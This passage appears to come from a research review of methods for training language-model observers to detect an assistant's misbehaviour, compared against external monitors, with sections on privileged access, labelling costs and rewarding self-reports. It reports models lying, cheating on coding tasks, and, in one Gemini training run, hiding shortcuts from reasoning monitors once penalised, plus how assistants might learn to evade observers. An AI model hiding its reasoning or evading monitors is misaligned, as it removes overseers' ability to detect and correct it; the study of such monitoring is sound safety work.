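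The first training stage uses two kinds of question. In one, the observer is given only a user's prompt and predicts something about the assistant's response, such as its opening phrase. In the other, a hidden instruction makes the assistant behave oddly, for instance by adopting the tone of a disappointed museum educator. The observer is given the response without the instruction and answers a reviewer's question about it, such as whether the assistant did what the user asked. The second stage is reinforcement learning with reasoning. It uses multiple-choice predictions and 4,520 counterfactual questions from CHIVE's pipeline, in which the observer predicts how often a behaviour will occur after an edit. The reward for each counterfactual question is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the observer's prediction and y is the rate estimated from ten responses.

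The observer for Qwen3.6-27B had a mean AUROC of 0.907 across five kinds of misbehaviour, including lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. An external monitor, the much larger GLM-5.3, scored 0.828 from the transcript alone, and asking the assistant directly gave 0.776. An earlier method that trains the assistant to be honest in general gave 0.864, or 0.884 with a special prompt. Giving the assistant itself the same kind of training as the observer, instead of using a separate observer, gave 0.877.

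Very little of the 0.907 can come from the counterfactual questions, because the mean was already 0.904 after the first stage, which has none (an appendix gives the first-stage mean as 0.907, the same as the final score). When the observer reasoned before answering, the second stage raised its AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823. But that stage combined counterfactual and multiple-choice questions, so their contributions can't be separated. The 0.823 also only matches GLM-5.3's score under the same conditions, and the observer did better when it answered without reasoning.

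The study uses measured effects more for testing the observer than for training it. In the sycophancy test, the observer has to say whether the assistant's conclusion would have been different if the user hadn't given an opinion. The researchers found the correct answer by sampling the assistant's responses with and without the opinion. In another test, with a setup borrowed from Betley and colleagues, the observer has to predict which way an estimate would shift if a donation depended on it. The observer gained most over the other methods on these two tests. A model can apparently learn to answer counterfactual questions quite well by practising on ordinary ones, which are far easier to produce.

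The training also unexpectedly made the assistant easier to monitor. Asking it directly, in its ordinary role, gave an AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776, and the external monitor improved slightly, to 0.848. The ability to report may have spread from one role to the other, or the assistant's behaviour may have become easier to recognise. The external monitor's small gain is some evidence against the second explanation, but the study doesn't settle the question. It also tested only one model, and the test for cheating had only 40 items.

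### Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider

The observer study attributes part of its result to *privileged access*, the idea that a model can use information about its own workings that an outsider can't. If that explanation is right, developers should train models to report on themselves. Otherwise, they could train a separate model on the same data, with the advantage that the monitored model's faults couldn't spread to it.

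The standard test trains two models on identical data about one of them and compares how well they predict that model's behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict simple properties of a short response, such as its second character or whether a number would be even. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same examples about Llama, managed 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%), so the advantage can't be due to one model being better at the task. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35%.

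Later papers describe this study in opposite ways. The observer study cites it as evidence that models predict themselves better than others can, while Karvonen and colleagues say that it found no privileged access. Both are right because they refer to different experiments. In the second experiment, which is much closer to what counterfactual prompts measure, Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict being swayed by a hint or by a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" In their example, Llama correctly predicted its own behavior 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behavior 76.5% of the time.

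Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) got a different result on hints in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and trained models to predict whether removing it would change Qwen3-8B's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. The table shows these results beside the two more recent ones.

| Study | What the models predicted | The model about itself | Trained outsider |
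|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Simple properties of Llama 70B's short responses | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint or follow-up would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint on Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effects of CHIVE's edits on Qwen3-8B and on Llama-3.1-8B | No advantage | Matched it in both directions |
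| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Misbehaviour by Qwen3.6-27B (AUROC) | 0.907 | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The largest gap, in the last row, is also the hardest to interpret. Both outsiders scored well below GLM-5.3, which had no training on this assistant. If the outsiders lacked only inside knowledge, they should have scored at least as well as GLM-5.3, which also lacked it.

One test asks whether the assistant lied when it claimed to be human or to have run some code. The answer is normally plain from the conversation, and GLM-5.3 had an AUROC of 0.995. In the study's detailed results, the trained outsiders scored between 0.52 and 0.63, close to guessing. They were also worse than GLM-5.3 at predicting properties of the assistant's responses (43% correct against 48%), although half of their training data had taught a similar task. So something went wrong with their training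 or with how the study read their answers, and the gap is weak evidence about privileged access. A fair comparison needs an outsider that does at least as well as a good untrained monitor.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. Each model trained on 23,944 questions about itself or about the other, and all the trained predictors came close to Opus. They can't fully explain why their result differs from Li and colleagues', who used nearly the same two models. They suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or that both models may first have to learn how the target generally behaves, which takes more data when the questions are as varied as CHIVE's. In that case, any private knowledge would show up only afterward.

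Response length may also matter. To predict Qwen's answer to an exam question without the hint, a copy of Qwen can work out its own answer, whereas Llama has to predict Qwen's mistakes. Binder and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which the model runs through its response internally and reads off the property. They found that this fails with longer responses. Their models did no better than a simple guess when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write. Most of CHIVE's questions concern long responses, so a model would have little chance of running through them internally. This doesn't explain why Binder and colleagues found no advantage on hints, where the answers could be just as short.

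Even if a model is clearly better than another model at predicting its own behavior, that doesn't prove it inspects itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the advantage may come from differences in the two models' training data or in how they learn. Testing a closely related model helps check for this. When Li and colleagues had models describe what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, so similarity seems to have been enough to do the task equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also reports that Song and colleagues found models no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than that of other models.

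There is good evidence that models have an advantage in predicting their own short responses, but no good evidence yet that this advantage extends to explaining ordinary behaviour. For now, a developer choosing between a model's self-report and a trained outsider should compare them directly on the behaviour of interest.

### What the labels would cost

CHIVE's training run for Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000 and produced 36,824 labels, or $0.71 per label. Karvonen and colleagues trained on about 22,000 of the 28,330 investigations and kept the rest for other purposes. At $0.90 per investigation, the ones used for training cost $0.54 per label. The table extends these prices to larger runs. Its last column assumes an investigator that costs a tenth as much as Opus, which Karvonen and colleagues consider achievable.

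| Number of labels | With Opus | With a cheaper investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $54,000 to $71,000 | $5,400 to $7,100 |
| 1 million | $540,000 to $710,000 | $54,000 to $71,000 |
| 10 million | $5.4 million to $7.1 million | $540,000 to $710,000 |

These prices exclude the target model's responses. A million labels would take about 600,000 investigations, each with ten responses to the original prompt and ten to each of five to eight edits, for a total of 36 to 54 million responses. CHIVE limits each response to 500 tokens, so the target model would write at most 18 to 27 billion tokens, plus the responses to prompts that the screening rejects. This is a minor expense for a small model, but for a large one it could exceed the cost of the investigator.

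Using more of the results from each investigation would lower the price per question. CHIVE takes at most four claims from each, while the observer study used nearly every suitable edit and got 4,520 training questions from 584 prompts, almost eight per prompt. At $0.90 per investigation, that would be about $0.12 per question, or somewhat more after paying for discarded investigations. However, a model learns less from eight questions about one prompt than from eight about different prompts.

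The labels may also need replacing. After the observer study's training, only 70% of the labels about what the assistant would do still fitted its new responses, even though the researchers had regularly trained it back towards the original. Training probably caused only part of the mismatch, because some labels would also have failed on fresh responses from the original assistant. A developer who repeats the process as a model changes will still have to measure at least some of the effects again each time.

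Planted cues are much cheaper because each label needs only the target model's answers with and without the cue, and no investigator. In a small demonstration, Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-20b on 800 exam questions and raised its score from 47 to 82, at a cost of about $6.25 including training. That result is narrow, however. Money isn't the main obstacle to training on varied edits, but it is less certain that ten times as many labels would make a model much better at explaining itself, since neither of Karvonen and colleagues' models clearly beat Opus on the filtered test questions.

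### Rewarding what a model says about itself

A report on misbehaviour is useful to a developer partly because the model has no incentive to distort it. If the developer uses the report to penalise the behaviour, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by reporting less. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* therefore advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because this could teach the assistant to evade the observer. The two roles share weights, and training one has already been shown to change the other, so separating them gives only limited protection.

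*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

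Counterfactual Simulation Training puts a different kind of pressure on the reasoning. It rewards the model for admitting a cue's influence if the cue really changed the answer and penalises the admission if it didn't, so the model gets less reward if it hides an influence. This applies only to influences that someone tests by editing the prompt, and the poor results on dissuading cues show that untested influences can be close to the training examples. The protection would also disappear if later training penalised the model for the influences it had learned to admit.

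Measured effects avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on the model's explanations. A developer who wants a hiring model to stop using religion can measure religion's effect by editing CVs, then apply consistency training to the decisions. This training doesn't use the explanations, so they remain available as an independent check. The model may learn to ignore only the edits used in training, so the developer should keep some ways of signalling religion out of the training data and measure their effects afterwards.
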